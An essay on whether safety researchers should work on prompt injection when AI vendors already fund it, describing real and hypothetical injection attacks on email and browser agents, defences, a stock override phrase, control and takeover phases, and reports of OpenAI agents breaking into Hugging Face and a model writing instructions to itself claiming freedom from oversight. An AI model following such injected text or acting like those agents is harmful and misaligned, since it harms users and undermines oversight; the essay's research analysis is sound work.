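# Should safety researchers work on prompt injection when AI vendors already have reason to fund it?

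## What prompt injection is, and what it means for research to be neglected

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and produces text. An attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the attacker's instructions against the wishes of the person it is working for. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. It matters most for agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or running code, because an injection can make an agent send away its user's files rather than just give a bad answer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the victim's system leaves instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read later.

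Vendors of agents (the companies that build or sell them, including the laboratories that train the models) lose business if outsiders can hijack their products, so they already have a reason to pay for work on prompt injection. The question is whether researchers who choose their topics mainly to reduce large-scale harm from AI should spend their time on it too. This is separate from whether agents are safe enough to release, since someone can think they are not and still think that vendors should fix the problem.

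### One attack from start to finish

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical attack on Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to read the unread emails and summarise the key points. An attacker has already sent this user an email containing instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. To write the summary, the agent has to load every unread message, including the attacker's, into the model's input, which also holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. If the model treats the attacker's text as another instruction, it searches the mailbox for the tax documents and sends them. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because the user gave the agent access to the mailbox and the agent is meant to be able to send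 email.

*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a similar case in a real product, the email application Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a single malicious email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the attacker could read. The user did not have to open the malicious email. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later.

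Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix doesn't work for language models. A model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content as one stream of text, and it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. A developer can label an email as data, but the model reads the label as part of the same stream. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and OpenAI doesn't expect one either. Schneier and Raghavan go further in *Why AI Keeps Falling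 for Prompt Injection Attacks*, writing that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". If they are right, researchers will have to do more than patch individual products.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) complained about this confusion. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. In practice, a jailbreak gives the customer what he wanted, and any harm falls mostly on others. The victim of an indirect injection is usually a customer who did nothing wrong and may well cancel the subscription.

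### Defences, and the research behind them

One family of defences trains the model to rank its sources of instructions. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) traced much of the problem to models giving a developer's text the same priority as text from users and third parties. OpenAI generated training examples in which instructions of different rank conflict, and used them to teach GPT-3.5 to ignore the lower-ranked ones. It reported large gains in robustness, even against types of attack absent from the training data. The method still needed work two years later. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues note that a model that seems to rank its instructions wrongly may only have failed to follow one, and that a model in training can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. Their new training set raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1%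 to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. It also brought the model to the ceiling of an internal test of prompt injection against agents. However, the attacks in that test were fixed in advance, so the result gives little evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Another approach is to catch the injected text before it does damage, usually with a separate AI system that scans what the agent reads. The main advantage, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), is that a company can update such a monitor quickly when a new attack appears, without retraining the model. Simple filters work poorly. David C advises against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Even more elaborate filters have trouble detecting attacks that look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing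 AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of an email that outside researchers had reported to the company. It looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with action items for the recipient and a statement that the assistant has full authorization to process employee profiles. In testing, it worked half the time. Recognising such a message as an attack is about as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it would need to do so.

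The remaining approach accepts that some injections will succeed and restricts what the agent can do afterwards. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would then have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has. Willison looks for what he calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing the data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts the third by limiting outbound network requests. An injection can still distort the user's answer, but it has far fewer ways to send data out. Ordinary software enforces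 rules like these, so an attacker cannot get around them by persuading the model. The rules do make the agent less useful, and OpenAI's head of security said that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone.

These defences are one kind of research output, and they range from training methods to designs for whole systems. Vendors do much of the work in-house, but not all of it. David C, for example, credits researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH with one of the first major publications on defending through design.

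Attack researchers find out what an adversary could do, and publish it or report it to the vendor. Greshake and colleagues did this for indirect injection before most agents existed. They classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud and self-spreading "worms", and demonstrated working attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chatbot and on applications they had built themselves.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that anyone can use to test a model or a defence, so that different companies' claims can be compared. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early benchmark for indirect prompt injection and also tested defences.

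Finally, theoretical work tries to explain why prompt injections succeed. In June 2026 Willison wrote up *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models tell whose words they are reading. The paper found that models rely heavily on style, more than on the markers meant to separate speakers. Text that imitated a model's private reasoning could override its training. When the researchers reworded such text to remove the style but keep the meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Every vendor can use a finding like this, including those that didn't fund it.

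### What "neglected" means

The idea that researchers should avoid well-funded problems comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described how GiveWell Labs, which became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would choose causes. It would ask what each problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it. It would favour causes that received little philanthropic money and attention relative to their importance and tractability (how easy it is to make progress on them). EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces how this became a standard tool under the name of importance, tractability and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. In it, importance is the good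 that comes from solving one per cent of the problem, tractability is the share of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar increases the resources. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person or dollar does.

The last factor can outweigh the others because it varies so much. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* compares the 100th person to join a field with the 10,000th. The 100th enlarges the field by about 1%, and the 10,000th by about 0.01%. If equal percentage increases produce equal progress, as 80,000 Hours roughly believes, the 100th person does about a hundred times as much good. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. If the returns to extra work in a field are constant or increasing, the size of the existing effort is no reason to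 stay away.

The framework can also lead to double counting. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* points out that a neglected cause can score well on all three criteria just because few people work on it, which leaves the problem serious and the best approaches untried. The same mistake can count against prompt injection. Someone who knows only that vendors spend heavily on it may score it low for being crowded, nearly solved, and short of good untried ideas, although the spending shows only that it is crowded.

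It is also unclear whose effort counts. Karnofsky's criterion concerned philanthropic resources, so a problem that attracted company money but no charitable money could in principle have met it. 80,000 Hours asks how much effort others will invest, whoever they are, so vendor budgets plainly count. The argument for leaving prompt injection to vendors depends on this second definition.

It also concerns the future, and a fast-moving problem that is neglected now may not stay neglected. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues called indirect injection completely uninvestigated. By November 2025, OpenAI was reporting thousands of hours of testing devoted to prompt injection, along with cash rewards for outsiders who found new attacks. A researcher in early 2023 who expected agents to become a major product might have predicted this funding and chosen another problem, even though the field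 was then empty. A case for or against injection research has to include such a forecast, but the forecast does not settle the choice, since early work can influence how the later money gets spent.

Neglectedness describes a field, while replaceability and counterfactual impact describe a person's work within it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if this person had not. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it. In July 2026, Willison recorded a case in which Ayush Paul found a way to make Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, leak a user's name, home city and employer through its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic paid him no reward, saying that it had already identified the problem internally, and has since fixed it. If that account is right, Paul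 was almost entirely replaceable as the discoverer of this flaw, and his report changed at most the date of the repair. The answer is less clear for Superhuman, which acted within days of hearing from PromptArmor, because nobody knows how long the flaw would otherwise have lasted or who would have found it. The size of a field doesn't determine either measure, since someone in a crowded field may take on a project that nobody else would have attempted, and a job in a nearly empty field may have forty good applicants.

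### Why vendors pay, and the three positions

An agent is worth paying for when its user can leave it alone with a mailbox, a bank account or a company's code, and the threat of injection makes that unsafe. OpenAI suggests that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its requests for confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with their email as it sees fit. In effect, it is asking customers to use less of its product. Some customers may not buy at all. ITPro reported that analysts at the research firm Gartner had warned companies to ban AI browsers over security risks, and Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the persistence of such attacks raised the question of whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. Resistance to injection has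 also become a selling point. When Anthropic released its Opus 5 model in July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said, in a remark quoted by Willison, that he was more excited about the model being the company's "least prompt injectable" yet than about any of its test scores.

There are three positions on what this commercial interest means for safety-motivated researchers. The first is that they should leave injection defence to vendors, who will pay for it to protect their own sales, and work on problems that no company has a reason to fund. The second is that injection is important enough, and far enough from solved, that they should work on it even though vendors do too. The third is that they should work only on the parts of the problem that vendors neglect because solving them would benefit everyone but bring little revenue to the company that paid for the work.

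## The case for leaving injection defence to agent vendors

The first argument for leaving injection defence to vendors is that they will probably pay for it whether or not anyone else does. Supporters can add that similar work by outsiders mostly replaces what vendors would have done. They can also argue that making agents safer may lead to faster AI adoption and weaker regulation, which someone worried about large-scale risk should not want. The argument that vendors have reason to fund the work themselves has the best evidence, and the one about regulation is the most speculative.

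### Why vendors would pay

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to find out which kinds of safety research AI companies do and which they are likely to neglect, so that other funders could avoid duplicating the companies' work. They collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Because companies don't publish everything, the researchers also considered what a company stands to gain from each approach. A reputation for safety attracts customers and skilled staff, and a serious accident can ruin it. Some research helps a company comply with current or expected regulations, and some also makes the product more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's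 judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful.

Prompt injection belongs in the category that Delaney and colleagues call robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour acceptable on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed by an attacker. Reputation, regulation and usefulness all give companies a motive to work on it. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, threatened users. Regulators may demand strong proof of robustness before they allow AI systems to perform surgery or drive cars. Most importantly, customers can use a robust system where mistakes have serious consequences. Delaney and colleagues accept that a more cautious system may lose some peak performance, but they think companies will often find the trade worthwhile, and that robustness work "will be key to further commercializing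 AI systems". They wrote this about a year before OpenAI released Atlas, and their argument applies even more clearly to an agent with access to a customer's mailbox.

Robustness accounted for 10 of the 80 papers published over two and a half years, behind human feedback with 31 and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, with 19. Delaney and colleagues conclude that robustness may be even less neglected than this count suggests. Companies are especially likely to leave robustness research unpublished, because publishing their defences may help attackers get around them. Delaney and colleagues also mostly found no reason to expect companies to lose interest in robustness. They were less hopeful about areas such as the safety of interactions between AI systems, where they found no papers.

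Vendors also have practical advantages. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to find injections that work on OpenAI's browser agent. In one internal demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. Asked to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind. An academic could build a similar attacker but could not retrain Atlas on the attacks it found. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a wider shift in which AI companies, along with non-profits that have more money and move faster than universities, increasingly do the work of making models safe and secure.

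The paper count is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten robustness papers may include little or nothing on prompt injection, since the category also covers problems such as a driverless car failing to recognise an unusual stop sign. Delaney and colleagues' example of misuse, a user extracting information about bioweapons, is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. In *IAPS*, a post introducing the report, Stein-Perlman (2024) objects that counting papers ignores their quality. In a comment on that post, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind reported that the dataset missed about half of his company's interpretability papers. Delaney replied that the search had covered only papers linked from company websites and titles containing certain keywords.

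If anything, papers missing from the count strengthen the case for leaving the work to vendors, because they mean that companies do more than the count shows. But Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety outside the large companies, said in another comment that research outside them had probably produced more safety progress in total. He was talking about safety research as a whole. If the same is true of prompt injection, a large vendor budget is weak evidence that the useful ideas will come from vendors.

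A company can also have a motive to work on a problem without having a motive to do enough of the work, or the right kind. Delaney and colleagues say this about safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Companies have plenty of reasons to develop these tests, but also a reason to make them too easy to pass. They therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists might support work on evaluations regardless of how much companies spend. A vendor that measures its own agent's resistance to injection faces the same temptation. Delaney and colleagues add that their analysis isn't enough to identify good funding opportunities, because it leaves out how promising each approach is and its other possible benefits and harms. Their report gives good grounds for expecting vendors to spend heavily on robustness, but it doesn't show that outsiders who work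 on it are wasting their time.

### How outside work can replace vendor work

Outside work would be wasted only if vendors did less whenever outsiders did more. Some effective altruists have argued that this happens with any safety work that companies have a commercial reason to do.

A company can spend money on making its models safer or more capable. Safety spending protects its brand and prevents the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits and new regulation, but each further dollar does less good because the worst problems are fixed first. The company therefore spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Suppose an outside researcher publishes a defence that the company would otherwise have developed itself. Once the company adopts it, its agents are already as safe as it had been willing to pay for, so another dollar on safety now earns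 less than one on capabilities. The company moves money from safety to capabilities until the returns are equal again, and its agents end up about as safe as they would have been anyway. The researcher has in effect saved the company money, which it may well use to develop more capable models faster. Every other vendor that adopts the defence saves money in the same way.

On this view, someone who does commercially useful safety work has close to zero counterfactual impact, whether inside a company or outside it. Even good work makes little difference if the company would otherwise have paid for something equally good.

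The replacement argument and the arguments below about adoption and warning signs come from writing on AI safety in general that does not mention prompt injection. Applying them to injection is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the replacement argument. The standard example of commercially motivated safety work is training models not to take harmful actions, and vendors have at least as clear a reason to stop criminals from hijacking their agents.

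Proponents of the argument treat it as a simplified model and concede that it has many limits. A researcher who cares about catastrophic risk will probably do better work than the market requires. Having such people at a company matters because training only for good test results could produce a model with hidden faults. Some companies may also spend more on safety than their commercial interests require. Saving a vendor money does little harm because safety budgets are small, and anyone who trusts the company to use the money well can count the saving as a benefit. The argument is much weaker against work that would help prevent a catastrophe but has little commercial value.

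Proponents of this argument also doubt that it mattered much until recently, because companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophic risk. They think this changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If companies now see safety and security as more important to their business, they will fund more of this work themselves, and outsiders will be more likely to duplicate it by accident.

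The mechanism is most convincing for work that closely resembles what vendors already do, such as one more training set of injected instructions. It is weaker for ideas that change the cost of safety. If someone found a cheap way to separate instructions from data inside a language model, as parameterised queries do for databases, each dollar spent on defence would buy far more protection, and vendors might well choose a higher level of safety. A published attack that defeats every existing product can have a similar effect, because it makes further spending on defence more valuable to vendors.

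The argument also compares only final outcomes and leaves out how long they take to reach. If an outside defence arrives a year before the vendor's own version would have, users get an extra year of protection, even if the vendor then cuts its budget. The argument rests on economic reasoning, not on measurements of how much vendors cut their budgets.

### Whether better defences speed up adoption

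A further worry is that if outsiders do manage to make agents safer, the main result may be that people adopt agents sooner. Suppose charities worried about rogue autonomous vehicles funded many research teams, which then spent their time making current vehicles safer. Their work would be important, but its net effect would be that people adopted the vehicles sooner.

Some critics of AI safety research think that much of it began with a concern about superintelligent AI, turned to aligning present systems as a way to learn to align future ones, and ended up testing and monitoring products much as a company's own safety team would. They agree that this work benefits society, but they object to funding it as though it were neglected, and they worry that wider adoption pays for the next, more capable generation of models. Injection defence fits this description well, since its most obvious effect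 is to let customers trust agents with more.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) makes a more general version of the argument. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while the problem remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems that leaders are likely to overlook. Dai concludes that, for someone concerned with existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Prompt injection is among the most legible problems in AI, because anyone can see what is wrong when an attacker gets an agent to resign on its user's behalf.

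In a simple model, extra safety work could raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory chooses its systems' level of capabilities, C, and S is the amount of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as capabilities grow and rises with more safety work. The laboratory gains C + k if it avoids catastrophe, where k is the value it places on a world without advanced AI, and nothing otherwise. It maximises its expected gain by choosing C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. When k is zero, it sets C equal to S, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 1/e, about 37%, however much safety work anyone does. When k is 1 and S rises from 2 to 4, the laboratory raises C from 1 to 3, and that chance falls from 61% to 47%.

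This result depends on the laboratory holding back because of the danger. If it would set C at 3 regardless, the same increase in safety work would raise the chance of survival from 22% to 47%. So it matters a great deal whether fear of prompt injection is holding vendors back.

Vendors have sold agents without having solved prompt injection. When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025) and listed the defences the company had built. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that the browser's agent mode "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025), but kept offering it. Outside researchers have kept finding flaws since then. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten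 days in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

Many customers have also started using agents without waiting for a solution. In a 2026 Menlo report on consumer AI, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their web browsers and 29% to their cloud storage. This is a problem for Dai's argument, which depends on leaders waiting for a solution to any problem they understand. One commenter on Dai's post thought that people can be remarkably good at not noticing obvious problems, given the right incentives.

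However, weak defences could also slow adoption after a product is released. In the same figures, only 20% had given agents access to their financial accounts and 23% to their health apps. The figures don't show why, and some people may have no use for an agent there. But a successful injection would do the most harm in these accounts, and better defences could plausibly persuade more people to grant access. Some well-informed users hold back altogether. Willison wrote at the launch of Atlas that the risks of browser agents still felt "insurmountably high" to him, and that he would not trust any of them until security researchers had tested them very thoroughly. He also complained that OpenAI had said too little about its defences against injection, and Stuckey published his fuller account the day after the launch. Customers like Willison may be few, but vendors seem to care what they think.

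The evidence on adoption also affects the argument about incentives, because both depend on how much injection matters to sales. If customers avoid vulnerable agents, vendors will pay for defences, and better defences will speed up adoption. If customers buy agents anyway, outside research will do little to speed up adoption, but vendors will also have less reason to fund defences, and the problem will be more neglected than it looks. Arguing that vendors shipped their agents regardless therefore also weakens the best reason for leaving the work to them. The truth may well be in between, with vendors paying for enough security to keep ordinary customers but not enough to protect a bank account.

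Even if better defences speed up adoption, researchers shouldn't necessarily withhold them. Another commenter was suspicious of the general form of Dai's argument, that people should avoid making something better because others will respond badly. One answer is to try to prevent the bad response. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), for instance, proposes licensing regimes in which regulators could block a deployment that poses more risk than society is willing to accept. Dai replied to the commenter that the same reasoning would excuse work on AI capabilities, which is also dangerous mainly because people may deploy the results too soon. That seems right, but injection defences also protect people directly, which a more capable model doesn't do by itself.

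### Whether visible failures lead to better policy

The remaining argument is that a donor who pays for work that prevents incidents may change very little in the long run, because others will feel less need to act. Visible incidents are warning signs that make companies, governments or the public take a risk more seriously. The alarm they cause leads to more safety work and so to fewer incidents, after which the alarm fades and people put in less effort. This adjustment is slow and uneven. A large incident can come suddenly after a period in which problems went unnoticed, and governments may do too much or too little in response. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate given the incidents people have seen, which may be far too low for dangers that give no warning, such as an AI system that behaves well only to seem safe.

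Unlike the replacement argument, this one applies even to safety work that no company would have done. The two also conflict in their strongest forms. If outside work only replaces what vendors would have done, it prevents no additional incidents, so it can't remove warning signs or speed up adoption. The arguments about adoption and warning signs are best seen as fallback positions for someone who accepts that outsiders can make agents more secure.

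Whether it is bad to prevent incidents depends on how dangerous AI systems are at the time. The argument distinguishes three phases:

- In Phase 1, AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody restrained them.
- In Phase 2, they could do so without control measures, such as monitoring and restrictions on what they can do, but not with them.
- In Phase 3, they could take over whatever control measures people used, so safety depends on whether they have acceptable goals or at least accept correction.

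During Phase 1, the world can survive a serious incident, and the incident may lead to regulation or even an international treaty. Measures that prevent the incident also remove that chance of regulation. In Phase 2, the same measures may be all that prevents a takeover, so companies must have them in place. Ideally, researchers would develop control and security measures early, and companies would start using them when Phase 2 begins. By this reasoning, making agents harder to hijack today could be slightly harmful. A hijacked agent that empties its user's bank account does limited damage, and legislators might respond to the scandal by making AI companies liable for what their agents do.

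The word "slightly" is important because small incidents can prompt safety work that prevents larger, more persuasive ones, so leaving agents insecure does not reliably produce a strong warning. Nobody knows when Phase 2 will begin, and companies may need a long time to install control measures. The argument also assumes that existential risk outweighs nearly everything else.

Anyone who gives weight to ordinary harms will object here, because criminals are already trying to use injection against real people. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals developing tools for such attacks. The loss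 to a user whose agent pays a thief is certain. That loss reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the public notices it, blames the AI companies, and gets a law passed that also helps against much more dangerous systems. Someone who gives enormous weight to extinction could still accept such losses, but would need some reason to think this sequence is likely.

There are reasons to doubt that prompt injections would serve as a warning sign. The commenter who questioned whether leaders would halt for an unsolved problem pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. People may get used to prompt injection even more easily. OpenAI compares it to scams and social engineering, which societies have long accepted as part of doing business online. Researchers had been demonstrating injections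 in public for more than three years before the Hugging Face break-in, yet proponents of the warning-sign argument credit the break-in with changing companies' incentives. One possible reason is that an injection has a human culprit, so the public may see it as another form of cybercrime for the police to deal with, whereas at Hugging Face the AI agents carried out the attack themselves.

Warnings don't always need victims. PromptArmor's report on Superhuman showed what a single malicious email could do without a real attack, so the warning-sign argument counts more heavily against research on defences than against research on attacks. It still counts a little against both, because Superhuman's quick response protected its customers but also removed the chance of a larger incident that politicians might have noticed.

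## The case for safety researchers working on injection

Even if vendors spend heavily on prompt injection, the remaining problem could be serious enough to justify more researchers. The strongest reason to think so is that nobody fully controls an agent that strangers can redirect. It is also doubtful whether vendors feel enough pressure to fix the problem before something goes badly wrong, and researchers who worry about catastrophe may test systems differently from people with a product to sell.

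### Who controls the agent

Much of AI safety research is about making sure that AI systems pursue acceptable goals. An injection can cause harm without changing those goals. Even a perfectly trained assistant will send out its user's tax documents if it mistakes an attacker's email for the user's request. A developer who has solved alignment, in the sense of building an agent that does whatever it believes its user wants, still has to stop other people from impersonating the user.

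The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, predicted that assistants with access to email and shared files would create a new class of vulnerabilities, in which attackers make the assistant reveal data or take malicious actions. This has since happened, but stealing someone's email is far from catastrophic. Safety researchers have more reason to worry about agents inside AI companies. In July 2026 two of Anthropic's staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company runs Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode", where a classifier approves or blocks actions so that the programmer doesn't have to approve each one. An attacker who could redirect those agents might be able to steal a model or tamper with the code that trains the next one. Anthropic has strong reason to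 protect its own code, but injection could reach the systems that safety researchers care about most.

Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Employees may not all fall for the same trick, but an injection that works on one agent may work on every agent that runs the same model with similar tools.

The attacker could also be an AI system. In September 2026, as Willison recorded, OpenAI reported catching a few of its models writing injections to themselves during training. When an agent runs out of room for text, it summarises its work and continues from the summary. During a routine programming task, one model added instructions to its summary saying that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, the instructions did not appear in a later summary, and the company described such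 cases as extremely rare. Still, if strangers can redirect an agent through the text it reads, an AI system with bad goals could in principle do the same to other agents.

AI systems that grade or check other AI systems also read untrusted text, so prompt injection could undermine the tools people use to supervise AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, treated weaknesses in these helper systems as the greater concern because they can affect the main system's alignment. It argued that an aligned main system that attackers can exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it can improve itself enough to fix the flaw.

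If future systems will fix the weakness themselves, today's researchers could work on something else, which is a serious objection to the argument from loss of control. But FAR.AI also considered that even superintelligent systems might never become robust. They might then exploit each other constantly, hold back for fear of retaliation, or reach some explicit agreement. Self-repair also doesn't help during the years when agents can do damage but can't yet repair themselves.

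### Robustness as a small part of safety research

Safety researchers had a similar debate in 2023, though mostly about jailbreaks and other deliberate misuse. In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, posted on the forum LessWrong, O'Gara (2023) argued that models should reliably refuse to help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that they did not. In one test he cited, adversarial prompts made GPT-4 misbehave in 46.9% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2.1%. Those models are long obsolete, but O'Gara was pessimistic because thousands of papers over a decade had produced mostly useless defences, and the best classifiers on a simple image benchmark still failed on three inputs in ten under a limited attack. He thought researchers could do better if they studied realistic attackers, and that a defence was worth having even if it stopped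 only the less skilled ones.

In the comments he wrote that robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research produced by people focused on AI safety, but that it should count as safety research. He expected the field to grow to about 10,000 people later in the decade. At the time it concentrated on a few topics, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check), and he doubted that these had room for so many newcomers. A topic that a dozen researchers are right to skip can still deserve a few hundred people out of 10,000. This is a good answer to the view that safety researchers should all avoid a problem because it isn't the most neglected one.

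The main objection in the thread came from a commenter who agreed with nearly everything in the post but thought that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse without making their models much more robust. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* takes up the same question. Under the commenter's plan, a company would check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous knowledge, have several AI monitors scan their queries, and pay people to review the most suspicious ones. It would then ban offenders and report them to the authorities. The monitors don't have to be very good. Suppose a plot needs 100 queries and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the plotter by the last query is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

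O'Gara replied that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system, and that more robust monitors would make it much cheaper. He estimated that having people read every query from a typical ChatGPT subscriber would cost $6.25 to $18.75 of the $20 monthly subscription, depending on wages. Companies would therefore rely on automated monitors, which attackers would try to fool. The commenter agreed that robustness would help a lot, but still thought existing models were probably good enough.

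He also doubted that misuse was the best problem for many altruists to work on. He argued that large-scale cybercrime would take so many queries that society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. He added in a footnote that serious misuse would threaten the commercial success of AI companies, which is close to the argument for leaving injection to vendors.

The monitoring plan works less well against prompt injection. It depends on the attacker being a customer whom the company can identify and ban, but an injection comes through an innocent customer from someone who may have no account. An injection may also need to succeed only once, and a monitor that catches 5% of attempts will miss a single targeted email 95% of the time. If a criminal sends the email to 100 users, the same monitor has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one copy, after which the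 vendor could block the rest. That figure holds only if the monitor has an independent chance of catching each copy, which is doubtful if the copies are identical. Monitoring therefore protects best against mass fraud and less well against a careful attack on one valuable agent, the kind of attack that someone worried about catastrophe would most want to stop.

### Whether vendors act before a disaster

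Vendors have a commercial reason to prevent injections, but it may not be fully strong until customers suffer public losses. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher known for finding injections, made a version of this argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay discussed by Willison (2025). The phrase comes from Diane Vaughan, who used it for organisations that ignore a safety rule, get away with it, and gradually come to treat the lower standard as normal. People have partly blamed this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

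Rehberger thinks AI companies are doing the same with the output of language models. They know that a model won't always follow its instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved, but they let it take consequential actions anyway. Because this usually goes well, vendors and their customers relax their guard over time or stop checking the agent's work. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

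Willison had been worried about injection for some time, and wondered whether anyone would care about it before it caused real economic harm. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He repeated the prediction in a podcast interview with Lenny's Newsletter, saying that people were using these systems in increasingly unsafe ways. In August 2026 he wrote that the disaster had still not happened, and that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

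If this account is right, vendors will spend too little until the disaster and probably a great deal afterwards. Outside researchers would then be most useful now, while commercial pressure is weak, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to stay away because vendors will fund the work.

How vendors and customers divide the losses could weaken the pressure further. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Mick McNeil: "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". His remark is honest, and regulators may well want banks to answer for the tools they use. But if the bank bears the loss when someone hijacks its agent, the vendor suffers only to the extent that the bank, or others who hear about the attack, stop buying.

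A slow repair is weak evidence of how little a vendor cares about prompt injection, because the problem is hard. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on the Word version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot alter the document a user was writing and copy the instructions into it, so that they spread from file to file. Greshake and colleagues had warned about this kind of self-spreading attack in 2023. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but no mitigation covered the whole class of attack. Microsoft may have tried hard and failed, since nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in a document it has to read.

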